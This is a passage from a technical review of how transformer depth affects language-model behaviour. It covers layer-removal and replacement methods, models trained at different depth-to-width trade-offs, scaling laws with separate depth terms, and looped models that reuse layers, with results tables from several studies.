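The growth is convincing evidence that training makes each layer's computation depend more on that of its neighbours. This counts against the view that trained layers make nearly independent refinements. The largest growth factors are less impressive than they look because they start from ratios of around 0.02. Kim and Lim also warn against comparing the factors across group sizes.

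The ratio's growth during training may not mean that the layers increasingly build on one another's results. Some of it could be growth in backup, because the ratio uses the length of U, which discards its sign, so cooperation and backup both count as coordination. Backup can even produce a higher ratio than cooperation. The ratio is 1/1 = 1 in the cooperation network, but in the backup network the last layer normally adds nothing, so the ratio involves dividing by almost zero.

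The deletion test has the same ambiguity. Subtracting U from the cooperation network's final state gives 4 − 1 = 3, which is the state without the joint contribution. In the backup network, it gives 1 − (−1) = 2, a state in which both layers have done the same job. Any harm to the backup network would come from adding this repeated work, which the intact network leaves out.

A random vector is also a weak control. In a state with thousands of numbers, a random direction barely overlaps with any particular direction that later layers use. A layer's real additions presumably lie mostly in directions that later layers do use, so subtracting almost any part of one would probably do more harm than subtracting a random vector. A stronger control would subtract an equally large part of the last layer's addition that doesn't depend on the earlier layers in the group. The size of the subtracted vector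 is also a problem. For groups of six in Pythia-6.9B, the typical connected component is 1.4 times as long as the last layer's whole addition, and subtracting even a random vector of that length multiplied perplexity by 898.

The method also produces off-distribution states. A group of six layers has 64 subsets, and in 57 of them at least one layer runs after the experimenter has skipped an earlier one, so it receives a state it wouldn't normally receive. Kim and Lim acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they measured only groups of adjacent layers. If a model identifies a book's author in layer 12 and looks up the author's birthplace in layer 19, no group of six adjacent layers contains both steps.

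### Replacing a layer's output instead of deleting it

Removing a layer sets its addition to zero, which may be far from any value that addition normally takes. Researchers can instead replace the addition with its average over many texts, or with the layer's addition on a different text, which is called resampling.

On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, the choice between setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average can make a large difference. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the midpoint is 2. Setting it to the average of 2 removes the distinction, which is a dose of 0. Setting it to zero on a true statement is a dose of −2, which makes the statement look more false than an actual false statement. On a false statement, zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the existing signal. In both cases, the experimenter meant to delete information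 about truth but has pushed the model towards "false". Averages are safer, though Ahmad and colleagues found that they are neutral only across many pairs of statements and can be far off for a particular pair.

Replacing a component's output instead of setting it to zero also reduces the distortion from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where one attention head in Pythia-160M mattered most. They found that normalisation magnified the remaining scores in 100% of cases when they set the head's output to zero, 99% when they replaced it with its average and 91% when they resampled it. They suggest either avoiding zeroing or keeping the normalisation divisor at its original value during the intervention.

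Replacing a layer's output with its average also helps with questions about depth, because the average is constant. It can't carry a result from earlier layers to later ones, so it shortens the longest possible chain of dependent steps as much as removing the layer does, while keeping whatever the layer adds to every text. A fitted linear correction, like the one Bahri and colleagues used, can still pass on a computation.

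But an average can be an unusual value. If a layer adds (1, 0) to half of all texts and (0, 1) to the other half, its average addition is (0.5, 0.5). The layer never produces this vector, which is about 30% shorter than either real addition. Resampling inserts an addition that the layer did produce, but for a different text. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied substantially with the prompt they drew from, so they averaged the effect over 15 prompts.

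The combination can also be off-distribution when both parts come from real inputs. Grant and colleagues prove this with a geometric example. Suppose all ordinary states lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which is outside the ordinary range at a distance of 1.41. Likewise, if a layer's addition comes from a text about chess and the rest of the state comes from a text about cooking, there may be no single input that would produce their sum.

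If a later layer can act as a backup for an earlier one, replacing them one at a time will make both seem unnecessary, whatever replacement is used.

### Removing equal blocks elsewhere

Comparing a block with others of the same length can still mislead, because removing some blocks can do far more damage than removing others. In Kim and Lim's tests, the intact Pythia-410M has a perplexity of 35. Removing layers 9 to 11 raises it to 80, while removing layers 5 to 7 raises it to 2,130. The intact Pythia-6.9B has a perplexity of 19. Removing layers 27 to 29 raises it to 35, while removing layers 1 to 3 raises it to 4,859.

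Suppose a researcher finds that Pythia-410M loses some ability without layers 5 to 7 but keeps it without layers 9 to 11. The ability might depend on something that layers 5 to 7 compute, or it might fail in any model with a perplexity in the thousands. A fairer comparison would remove blocks whose absence harms the model's predictions on ordinary text by similar amounts, even if the blocks differ in length. If the ability disappears when one such block is removed but survives when another is, general damage is a less likely explanation.

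Similarity between layers' states doesn't reliably identify these blocks. Kim and Lim scored blocks by a standard similarity measure and compared the scores with the harm from removal. In the Pythia and OLMo models, removing blocks with more similar states tended to do less harm. In Amber-7B there was almost no relationship, and removing the adjacent pair of layers with the most similar states raised perplexity from 11 to 56, while removing the least similar pair raised it to 27. Scores based on the connected component correlated with the harm in the expected direction in every model, but the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.94.

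Matching blocks by how much damage their removal causes controls for the general effects of removal, but removing two matched blocks may still disrupt later layers in different ways. Removing a block could barely affect ordinary text prediction yet produce states that happen to disrupt the ability being tested.

### Models that trained with layers missing

Some training methods expose a model to missing layers. LayerDrop skips a random selection of layers at each training step, so the remaining layers learn to work without them. LayerSkip also skips layers at random, later ones more often, and trains the model to predict the next token from intermediate states so that it can stop early. Removing a layer from a model trained in either way gives the later layers inputs much like those they received in training.

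Training with random layer skipping prepares a model for the removal of a single layer, but may not prepare it for the removal of a long block. If training skips each of 32 layers independently with a probability of 20%, any given layer is missing in one step out of five, but all four layers of a particular block are missing together only once in 625 steps. On average, more than six layers are missing at a time, and all 32 run together only about once in 1,260 steps.

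Training a model to stop at earlier layers doesn't make the final layer's effect negligible. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) compares how far each layer moves the hidden state in several models. In a LayerSkip model, as in the conventional ones, the final layer moves it much further than the middle layers do.

Randomly dropping layers during training largely solves the problem of unfamiliar states, at least for small removals, but it changes the model being studied. If a prediction depends on one layer alone, the model will get it wrong whenever training skips that layer, so training favours arrangements in which other layers can fill in. In terms of the toy networks, it rewards backup and penalises cooperation. If a LayerDrop model can do without layer 20, that may therefore be a result of its training, and an ordinary model might still depend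 on the same layer. Healing a pruned model with fine-tuning has a similar drawback, because it also makes the gap familiar by changing the weights.

A model trained with random layer dropping also has to use one set of weights at many depths. With eight of its 32 layers removed, it may do worse than a 24-layer model whose weights had to work at only one depth. Training both models on the same data and comparing them on the behaviour in question would show how closely removing layers approximates training at the lower depth. However, this comparison requires training a shallower model, which layer removal was meant to avoid.

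## Training models that trade depth for width

Training a separate model at each depth avoids the main weakness of removing and repeating layers, because each layer is trained with the layers it will run with. The researcher keeps the number of weights and the training text the same, as with the Gemstones models, so that neither can explain a difference between depths.

### New combinations of familiar words

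Petty and colleagues made room for additional layers by shrinking only the feed-forward blocks. They tested whether deeper models are better at compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of familiar words and structures. For example, a model trained on sentences that use "hedgehog" only as a subject should also handle sentences that use it as an object.

The models came in three size classes, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. The smallest class had 1 to 7 layers and the other two had 1 to 32. Each model trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then for 10,000 steps on each of four tasks. In COGS, the model gives the logical form of an English sentence, and COGS-vf is the same task with a simpler notation. In GeoQuery, the model turns questions about US geography into database queries, and in the last task it turns active sentences into passive ones.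 An answer counts as correct only if the whole output is right.

These are the results for the largest class, from one run per model:

| Layers | Feed-forward size | Perplexity | COGS | COGS-vf | GeoQuery | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 28.4 | 21.5% | 36.8% | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 49,000 | 18.6 | 66.2% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 24,000 | 15.9 | 72.4% | 71.9% | 80.0% | 89.8% |
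| 6 | 15,000 | 15.2 | 75.1% | 83.1% | 78.2% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 11,000 | 14.9 | 75.2% | 82.6% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| 12 | 6,998 | 14.6 | 76.3% | 84.3% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 4,907 | 14.5 | 76.3% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 87.2% |
| 24 | 2,816 | 14.4 | 78.0% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| 32 | 1,770 | 14.7 | 78.8% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 90.2% |

Most of the benefit of depth comes from the first few layers. In the largest class, a second layer adds 45 points on COGS, and the next 30 layers together add 13. The smaller classes show the same pattern. At 1, 2 and 32 layers, the middle class scores 19.4%, 65.5% and 75.7% on COGS. At 1, 2 and 7 layers, the smallest class scores 12.4%, 58.2% and 72.3%.

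Perplexity was lowest at 5, 12 and 24 layers in the three classes and rose in deeper models. Petty and colleagues link this rise to feed-forward blocks becoming narrower than the residual stream, so they can no longer carry all its information. That can't be the whole reason, because the 32-layer model in the table has higher perplexity than the 24-layer one, even though its feed-forward size is well above its residual stream width of 1,024.

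Scores on COGS levelled off partly because the models had already solved the easier cases. When the researchers separated new uses of familiar words from new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested clauses, depth helped mainly with the words. Even the deep models in the largest class consistently failed on the structures, so the plateau doesn't mean that a few layers are enough for the whole task.

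The design keeps each attention block the same size, so deeper models have more attention weights in total. In the largest class, the attention blocks hold about 4 million weights at one layer and 101 million at 24, out of 374 million in both cases. Some of the gain might therefore come from moving weights from feed-forward blocks to attention, rather than from a longer sequence of steps. Narrowing the whole model in proportion would keep attention's share constant.

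### Matching models on loss

The deeper models also predicted ordinary text better. This may help them generalise for reasons unrelated to combining words, for instance because they have learned more about each word. Petty and colleagues therefore compared models with equal perplexity. They took a shallow model at the end of its training as the reference, found the earlier checkpoint at which each deeper model had reached the same perplexity, and fine-tuned the reference model and these checkpoints on the tasks. They then repeated this with successively deeper reference models.

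In the 134-million-parameter class, the deeper models still did better on COGS, up to about six layers. The researchers made a similar correction during fine-tuning by comparing models when they had equal loss on sentences like those in the fine-tuning data. The deeper models again generalised better to the new combinations. Both checks used a single run per model.

Matching models on loss can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If extra layers improve prediction by helping the model combine words, the lower loss is part of depth's effect.

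Models with the same loss can still differ in their abilities. Suppose a shallow model ends training with a loss of 3.0, with 1.5 from errors on rare words and 1.5 from errors on sentence structure. A deeper model might reach 3.0 earlier in training, with 1.9 from words and 1.1 from structure. At that point the deeper model has trained on less text and learned fewer words, so it could do worse on a test of rare words even if depth helps it with structure.

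If deeper models keep their advantage over shallower models with the same loss, that is good evidence that depth does more than improve prediction in general. If the advantage disappears, depth may still matter, and the unmatched comparison is the better estimate of its total effect.

### Grade-school mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger effect of depth in models trained only on artificial maths problems. Each problem describes how quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, depend on one another. The sentences come in random order, and some of the quantities are irrelevant. The model writes out a step-by-step solution for one quantity, which counts as correct only if all the calculations and the final answer are right.

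The researchers trained models of five depths in two sizes, the larger with about twice as many weights as the smaller. The accuracies are averages over all their test sets.

| Layers | Width, smaller size | Accuracy | Width, larger size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 72.2% | 1,920 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 960 | 90.3% | 1,344 | 91.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 91.9% | 1,088 | 92.1% |
| 16 | 640 | 92.5% | 960 | 95.0% |
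| 20 | 576 | 94.0% | 832 | 94.7% |

The 20-layer model of width 576 scored 25 points higher than the 4-layer model of width 1,920, even though it had less than half the weights. As in the study of compositional generalisation, though, most of the gain from adding layers came early, between four and eight layers.

The gap widened as problems got longer. The harder training set contained problems with up to 21 arithmetic operations. With the question placed after the problem, the wide 4-layer model solved 71.7% of problems with exactly 21 operations and 27.3% of those with 32. The 20-layer model of width 576 solved 99.8% and 87.4%. Longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong, but that explains only part of the 4-layer model's drop. If it had kept the same accuracy per operation, it would still have solved about 60% of the 32-operation problems.

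Depth matters even when the model writes out its steps. Ye and colleagues argue that this is because the model must work out which quantities the answer depends on before it starts writing. They trained small classifiers on the states at different layers of the finished models to predict whether a quantity was needed. The classifiers were accurate at early layers for quantities the question depended on directly, but only at later layers for quantities several links away. This suggests that the model works backwards from the question over successive layers.

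One layer might handle several steps of a plan with some loss of accuracy, so the researchers don't claim that a plan of t steps needs t layers. They also expect shallower models would be enough if the training solutions spelled out the backward planning, because the models could then plan in text.

### Latent reasoning, where width seemed to win

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its final state back in as the next input instead of writing an intermediate step as a word. This state is called a latent thought. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) studied whether a latent thought can hold several candidate solutions at once. As part of the study, they trained small models from scratch on puzzles that require following links from one invented category to the next, such as "every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket".

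One series of trained models had about 15 million parameters each. Another had a constant width of 768, so its deeper models had more weights. Each model was also tested without its latent thoughts. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Layers | Width, equal parameters | With thoughts | Without | With thoughts, width 768 | Without, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% | 96.0% | 30.9% |
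| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 54.4% |

With the same number of parameters, the 2-layer model beat the 12-layer one by 24 points, the opposite of the result for maths problems. One likely reason is that latent thoughts add sequential steps without adding layers. Each thought goes through all the layers again, and the model was trained to reach one further link with each thought. Two layers may be enough for a single link. In the maths problems, the training solutions didn't include the backward planning, so the model had to do it within its layers.

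The task may also need a minimum width, because a thought that keeps many candidates open needs enough dimensions to represent them. Two-layer models scored 67.1% at width 128, 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. At width 64, going from 2 layers to 12 raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%. A minimum width can make the better depth depend on the budget. With a small budget, a deep model falls below the minimum width, so the shallow model does better. With a budget large enough for both to reach it, the deep model might do as well or better.

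The models with a constant width of 768 lost almost as much accuracy with depth as the ones that got narrower, so lack of width doesn't explain the whole result. The 12-layer model of that width could in principle match the 2-layer one, since ten of its layers could learn to add nothing, so its lower score must come from how training went.

When the models in this experiment are tested without latent thoughts, the deeper ones do better, scoring 70.0% against 30.9% at equal parameter counts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that deeper models learn a shortcut, in which they get the answer straight from the question and make little use of their thoughts. Testing without thoughts has a weakness, however, because a model that relied on them in training receives unfamiliar input when they are missing.

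The paper concludes that width matters far more than depth, but its separate tests of width and depth don't hold model size constant. Going from width 64 to 768 multiplies the weights in the layers by 144, while going from 2 layers to 12 multiplies them by only six. One pair of models has the same number of weights in the layers. The model with 8 layers at width 64 reached 67.3% accuracy, and the one with 2 layers at width 128 reached 67.1%.

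### Scaling laws with separate terms for depth and width

As Petty and colleagues recount, Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss depends mainly on the number of parameters and, within reasonable limits, only weakly on how a model divides them between depth and width. Tay and colleagues concluded in *Scale Efficiently* (2021) that this division does matter for tasks after pretraining, and that adding depth generally helps more than adding width, but they didn't control for size.

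The two conclusions are compatible, because one ability can change with little effect on average loss on web text. Ye and colleagues point out that mathematical reasoning makes up a tiny share of such text, so a model could get much better at it without a visible change in loss. They also cite their group's earlier work, which found that size alone determined how much knowledge a model could store, even with only two layers.

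More recent work gives depth and width their own terms. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* proposes a fuller version of the simple formula given earlier:

loss = a/m^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + E

where m is the width, L the number of layers, D the amount of training data and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. A fit to about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave α = 0.98 ± 0.08, β = 1.2 ± 0.3 and γ = 0.30 ± 0.01. The formula matched the measured losses to within 0.4% on average. The uncertainty is largest for depth, probably because the models varied too little in shape to pin it down.

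The exponents determine how the best depth should grow with size. With N weights in the layers, the lowest loss comes when L grows as N raised to the power

1 / (1 + 2β/α)

This is 1/3 with equal exponents, which is the cube-root growth mentioned earlier, and 0.29 with the fitted values. Varying β within its stated uncertainty changes the fitted result to between 0.25 and 0.35.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* measured the best shape directly, with 152 combinations of depth and width at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the parameter count to the power 0.46, so a model with ten times the parameters would have 2.9 times the layers and 1.9 times the width. The best depths in the study of compositional generalisation agree fairly well with this. They rose from 5 to 24 layers while the weights in the layers rose about 37-fold, from roughly 8 to 308 million,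 which gives a power of 0.44. (Most of the 41 million parameters in the smallest class are embeddings.) This second estimate is weak because it rests on only three sizes, and the researchers had fixed the width of each class in advance.

The direct measurements therefore favour depth more than the Chinchilla fit does. Differences between the experiments could explain this. The models in the 152 shapes were tiny and processed text one byte at a time, and their head counts, feed-forward proportions and amounts of training text varied with their size or shape.

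*The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that transformers should be wider rather than deeper, because training signals weaken as they pass back through many layers and wider models preserve them for longer. If so, the limit on useful depth partly reflects how well current methods train deep models. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that researchers often scale depth and width in proportion, but that existing theory could not show this was the best use of compute, or distinguish the separate gains from depth and width from the gains from total size.

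*Inverse Depth Scaling* examined what additional layers do in Pythia models, which a scaling law for depth doesn't show. The average change that a middle layer makes to the state shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth. A deeper model thus takes smaller steps, and doesn't seem to do the work of a shallower model first and then add new stages. Toy networks trained to imitate a deeper network supported the idea that layers average out one another's errors. When each layer of the imitated network had its own random weights, the loss fell in inverse proportion to depth. When its layers were identical, so that the state changed smoothly, the loss eventually fell in inverse proportion to the cube of depth, much faster than in language models. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that these results don't explain why the layers become so similar, and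 looks for the cause in the attention blocks.

A general improvement with depth is therefore weak evidence for a claim about sequential steps. The evidence is stronger if the advantage of depth grows with the number of steps in the problem, as it did in the maths experiment.

### Learning rates and initialisation

Training settings that suit one depth may not suit another. If one training step changes what each layer adds by the same small amount and in the same direction, the final state of a 20-layer model moves five times as far as that of a 4-layer model. A learning rate chosen for the shallow model may therefore be too high for the deep one, and a rate chosen for the deep model may leave the shallow one undertrained.

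Changing the number of layers also changes the size of their summed outputs at initialisation. If every layer starts with random weights and adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum after L layers has a length of about √L, or 2 for four layers and 4.5 for twenty. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/√L keeps the sum the same size whatever the model's depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* scaled the weights of the imitated network by this factor in its toy experiments for the same reason.

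Two lines of work from 2025 address these problems in language models. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* attributes the weak contribution of deep layers largely to the common practice of normalising the state before each block. The state grows as layers add to it, so each later addition changes it relatively little. CompleteP is a set of rules for adjusting initialisation, learning rates and the size of each layer's update according to the model's depth, so that settings tuned on a shallow model also work on a deep one.

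Without such rules, a researcher can search for the best learning rate separately at each depth, with the same number of attempts for each. She should also compare training losses. If a deeper model that is at least as wide as a shallower one fits its training data worse, the likely cause is poor training, for the same reason as with the 12-layer latent reasoner.

### Heads, compute and seeds

A narrower layer must have fewer or smaller attention heads. Ye and colleagues kept each head at 64 dimensions, so their smaller 4-layer model had 21 heads per layer (84 in total) and their 20-layer model had nine (180 in total). Rizvi-Martel and colleagues instead kept eight heads per layer, so each head shrank from 96 dimensions in the 2-layer model to 40 in the 12-layer model. Having fewer heads in a layer limits how many places in the text a token can read from separately, and making heads smaller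 limits how much each can distinguish. A result that depends on depth itself should hold under either choice.

Models with equal parameter counts also differ in compute. Petty and colleagues' 32-layer model with 374 million parameters needs about 9% more operations per token than their 1-layer model, by the formula they use. Training the 1-layer model on about 9% more text would remove that difference. The difference in training time is larger because a layer can't start until the previous one has finished. The time per training step grew linearly with depth, so a shallow model can train on considerably more text in the same time. The researchers therefore recommend shallower models than usual for a given number of parameters, even though depth improved scores.

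Some results vary so much between runs that one run is of little use. In the table for the 374-million class, accuracy on passive sentences is 89.8% with four layers and 18.8% with six, which surely isn't an effect of depth. If each run ended up near 90% or near 20% with equal probability, whatever the depth, half of all comparisons between two single runs would show a difference of about 70 points. Petty and colleagues averaged over five runs for their main plots, but used single runs for the loss-matched comparisons and for the split between words and structures.

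Repeating runs may not resolve all the uncertainty in a result. The main text of the latent reasoning paper reports 95.2% accuracy for the 8-layer model of width 768, but the three repeated runs in its appendix average 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so something else about the training may have differed too.

### Crossing depth with training-set size

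Training every model on the same data rules out differences in data as an explanation, but the effect of depth may still depend on how much data there is. A shallow model might fail because it can't learn the task at all, or because it needs more examples than it got.

A researcher can test whether extra depth only reduces the data needed or is necessary for the behaviour by training a model at every combination of depth and data size. Depths of 4, 8 and 16 layers and datasets of 1, 4 and 16 billion tokens give nine combinations, each preferably trained several times. If the 4-layer model trained on 16 billion tokens matches the 16-layer model trained on 4 billion, the extra depth has saved data on this task. If the 4-layer model stops improving at a level well below the others, a depth limit becomes more plausible, although a training problem could produce the same plateau.

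Under the scaling law that adds separate terms for depth and data, going from 4 layers to 16 at a fixed width should lower the loss by the same amount at every data size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* acknowledges that interactions between depth and data, which the law leaves out, may matter, especially in small models. If both models solve nearly every problem, their accuracies will be close however much their losses differ, so the tests should include problems that even the best model sometimes fails.

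None of the experiments above combines every depth with every amount of training text. Among the 152 shapes, larger models trained on more text, while Petty and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Their intermediate checkpoints come closest, since they show each depth after different amounts of text. But a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished short run if the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so each combination of depth and amount of text needs its own run.

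The amount of data can also mean either the number of different examples or the number of training steps. A researcher can hold the training steps fixed and repeat a smaller set of examples more often, which tests whether variety matters but encourages memorisation. Or she can use every example once and train for fewer steps, which also reduces the compute. Artificial tasks make both easy to try, because a program can generate as many new problems as needed. They also let her vary the number of reasoning steps in a problem, which matters because problems with more reasoning steps may require both more layers and more data.

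## Training models that reuse the same layers

With a fixed number of weights, adding separate layers makes a model narrower, but a looped model can run its layers more times without changing its width or number of weights. Training with the loop from the start also avoids a problem with repeating the layers of an ordinary model, which gives them inputs unlike those they saw in training.

### A three-way comparison

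At a given width, an ordinary deep model has both more layer passes and more weights than a shallow one. Training three models on the same text can separate the effects of these two differences. The shallow model runs k layers once. The looped model runs k layers r times, reusing the same weights each time. The deep model runs k·r distinct layers once each.

The shallow and looped models have equal numbers of weights, so a difference between them comes from the extra passes. The looped and deep models make equal numbers of passes, so a difference between them comes from the extra weights. The share of the deep model's advantage that passes alone provide is

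share = (shallow loss − looped loss) / (shallow loss − deep loss)

Sukthanker and Cameron trained such a trio from scratch, with a shallow model of 113 million parameters. In the looped model, only layers 4 to 7 run twice, and these four extra passes match the deep model's four extra layers.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layer passes | Training tokens | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
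| Shallow | 12 | 12 | 1.50 billion | 1.00 | 3.308 |
| Looped | 12 | 16 | 1.50 billion | 1.22 | 3.289 |
| Deep | 16 | 16 | 1.50 billion | 1.22 | 3.268 |
| Shallow, more text | 12 | 12 | 1.83 billion | 1.22 | 3.250 |

The deep model's loss is 0.040 lower than the shallow model's, and the loop recovers 0.019 of that, or 48%. The other 0.021 comes from giving the four additional layers their own weights.

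These results are uncertain because Sukthanker and Cameron report one loss for each model and give neither the number of training runs nor error bars. If repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 0.014, and a gain of 0.019 could easily be luck. Training details can also affect the loss. In the same experiment, a shallow model trained on 1.80 billion tokens reached a loss of 3.278, while one trained on 1.83 billion reached 3.250. This difference of 0.028 is larger than the gain from looping, and less than 2% more text can hardly explain it. Perhaps one run continued a finished model and the other followed a single, longer learning-rate schedule.

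The last row of the table shows the effect of using the loop's extra training compute to train the shallow model on more text instead. This lowered the model's loss by 0.058, three times as much as the loop did. The loop is therefore a poor use of compute at this size, but the result doesn't show that the extra passes were useless, because the model with more text also had more to learn from.

Extra passes through the same layers don't always help, either. The researchers trained another model that ran its looped layers a random number of times on each batch. When tested with two runs of those layers, it had a loss of 3.318, slightly worse than the shallow model's. A design that feeds the input back in at every run had an even higher loss of 3.389 with four runs.

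### When extra weights do harm

Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Before You Leap*, made the same comparison with models trained on only 100 million words, repeated about ten times. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layer passes | BLiMP accuracy |
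|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 12 | 12 | 75.2% |
| Looped | 12 | 48 | 76.2% |
| Intermediate | 24 | 24 | 73.8% |
| Deep | 48 | 48 | 70.8% |

Comparison with the shallow model shows that looping did not cause most of the looped model's 5.4-point advantage over the deep model. Without that comparison, a researcher might credit looping with the whole advantage. Extra passes added about one point, which is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12), while extra weights lowered performance by more than five points. The deep model fitted its training text best, with an average training loss of 1.26 against 1.88 for the shallow model in one set of runs, so it had probably memorised text it saw repeatedly. Hotta and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each depth, which makes badly tuned training a less likely explanation.

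Even the one-point gain isn't purely an effect of the extra passes, because the looped model also adds the original word embeddings back to the state after every pass, and the shallow model doesn't.

### How much one more pass is worth

Sukthanker and Cameron cite *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) for the general finding that one recurrence, meaning one more run of a block, is worth about half a distinct block. Hotta and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that replacing independent layers with shared ones raises the loss at equal training compute.

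If the second run of a four-layer block is worth half a distinct block, it adds the equivalent of two layers, and the looped 113-million-parameter model should predict text about as well as an ordinary 14-layer model. The looped model recovered 48% of the gap in loss between 12 and 16 layers. If loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, as it roughly does in larger language models, that corresponds to about 13.6 layers, which is close to the predicted 14 and makes the second run worth about 0.4 of a distinct block. Each model has only one measured loss, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

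Repeating layers seems to help more on some reasoning tasks. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic reasoning problems. According to Sukthanker and Cameron, a model with k layers looped L times nearly matched one with k·L distinct layers. Looped language models in the same work had worse perplexity than ordinary models at equal compute, but came close to deeper models on reasoning tasks and sometimes beat them.

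### Reasoning and stored knowledge

A plausible reason for the difference is that another pass can let a model look up a second fact after it has found the first, as with the author and the birthplace, but can't supply facts that the weights don't hold. Some reasoning problems need hardly any stored facts. For example, a prompt that sets a = 3, b = 8, c = a and d = b and asks for c contains all the facts needed to answer.

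Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained models that can be used to test this idea. The table shows three of them, all as wide as a standard 1.7-billion-parameter model. The last column, calculated from the scores, is the share of the deep model's advantage that looping recovers.

| Measure | 4 layers, once | 4 layers, 6 times | 24 distinct layers | Share recovered |
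|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text | 2.29 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 52% |
| Questions from memory | 10.4 | 15.1 | 18.6 | 57% |
| Questions about a given passage | 14.3 | 23.7 | 29.6 | 61% |
| Maths word problems | 2.2 | 3.4 | 13.6 | 10% |
| Reasoning primitives | 16.6 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 96% |

Reasoning primitives are short artificial tasks, such as copying words or tracking variables as in the example above. The looped model nearly matched the deep one on these tasks with only four distinct layers. On questions answered from memory, it closed little more than half of the gap, as it did for loss. These results support the distinction between reasoning and knowledge.

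Looping hardly helped on the maths word problems, even though they also require reasoning. They may need more stored knowledge about language and arithmetic than four layers can hold. The pattern also changes with model size. At the width of a 360-million-parameter model, looping four layers eight times recovered 31% of the gap on questions answered from memory but only 19% on reasoning primitives.

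One comparison by Kapl and colleagues gave mixed results, although they describe looping as consistently beneficial at equal parameters. At the larger width, running 12 layers twice instead of once raised the score on reasoning primitives from 35.4% to 41.2%, but the loss worsened from 2.01 to 2.07 and the score for answering questions from memory fell from 17.3 to 15.3. A looped model can't easily learn to do nothing on its extra passes, because the same weights must do useful work on the first. The researchers trained the looped models with the same settings as the ordinary ones, so better settings might improve the looped models.

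Results in *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) complicate the distinction further. SanSi is a looped model that chooses among given answers without writing any text. It runs its 24 layers up to eight times. The researchers built it by fine-tuning Ouro-1.4B, a language model pretrained with four loops. They gave the same fine-tuning to SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model with the same number of layers and width. On about 10,000 questions, SanSi scored 72.0% and SmolLM2 scored 58.4%. SanSi's lead was largest on knowledge questions, at 17.6 points, compared with 15.1 on multi-step reasoning and 3.1 on classification.

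Gan and colleagues conclude that loops improve how a model uses its knowledge without increasing how much it stores. That could be right, since a multiple-choice question may require a model to retrieve several facts and compare them. They also describe a science question that SanSi got wrong after every loop but a larger ordinary model got right.

The size of the lead is harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. Ouro and SmolLM2 were pretrained differently, so some of the lead on knowledge questions may come from differences in their training text. To rule this out, the researchers also fine-tuned Ouro to answer after one loop, and it scored 58.6%, about the same as SmolLM2. But Ouro's weights had been pretrained for four loops, and the fine-tuning trained only small additions to them. A model pretrained on Ouro's text without looping might have done better, but the comparison didn't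 include one.

### Changing the number of passes in use

A researcher can test the effect of depth in a single looped model by keeping the weights fixed and changing how many times the loop runs at inference. If the number of runs varied during training, the later layers should be able to process the resulting states.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. The first two layers and the last two each run once, and the middle four repeat as many times as the user chooses. They trained the model on 800 billion tokens, repeating the middle layers a random number of times for each text. In the table, ARC-Challenge and SciQ are sets of science questions.

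| Runs of the middle layers | Layer passes | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29.3% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 43.5% | 28.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 36 | 58.5% | 35.2% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 68 | 64.7% | 37.7% | 93.9% |
| 32 | 132 | 65.2% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

Accuracy rises with the number of passes and then levels off. The model solved none of GSM8K's maths problems with one pass and 35% or 42% with 32 passes, depending on the scoring rule.

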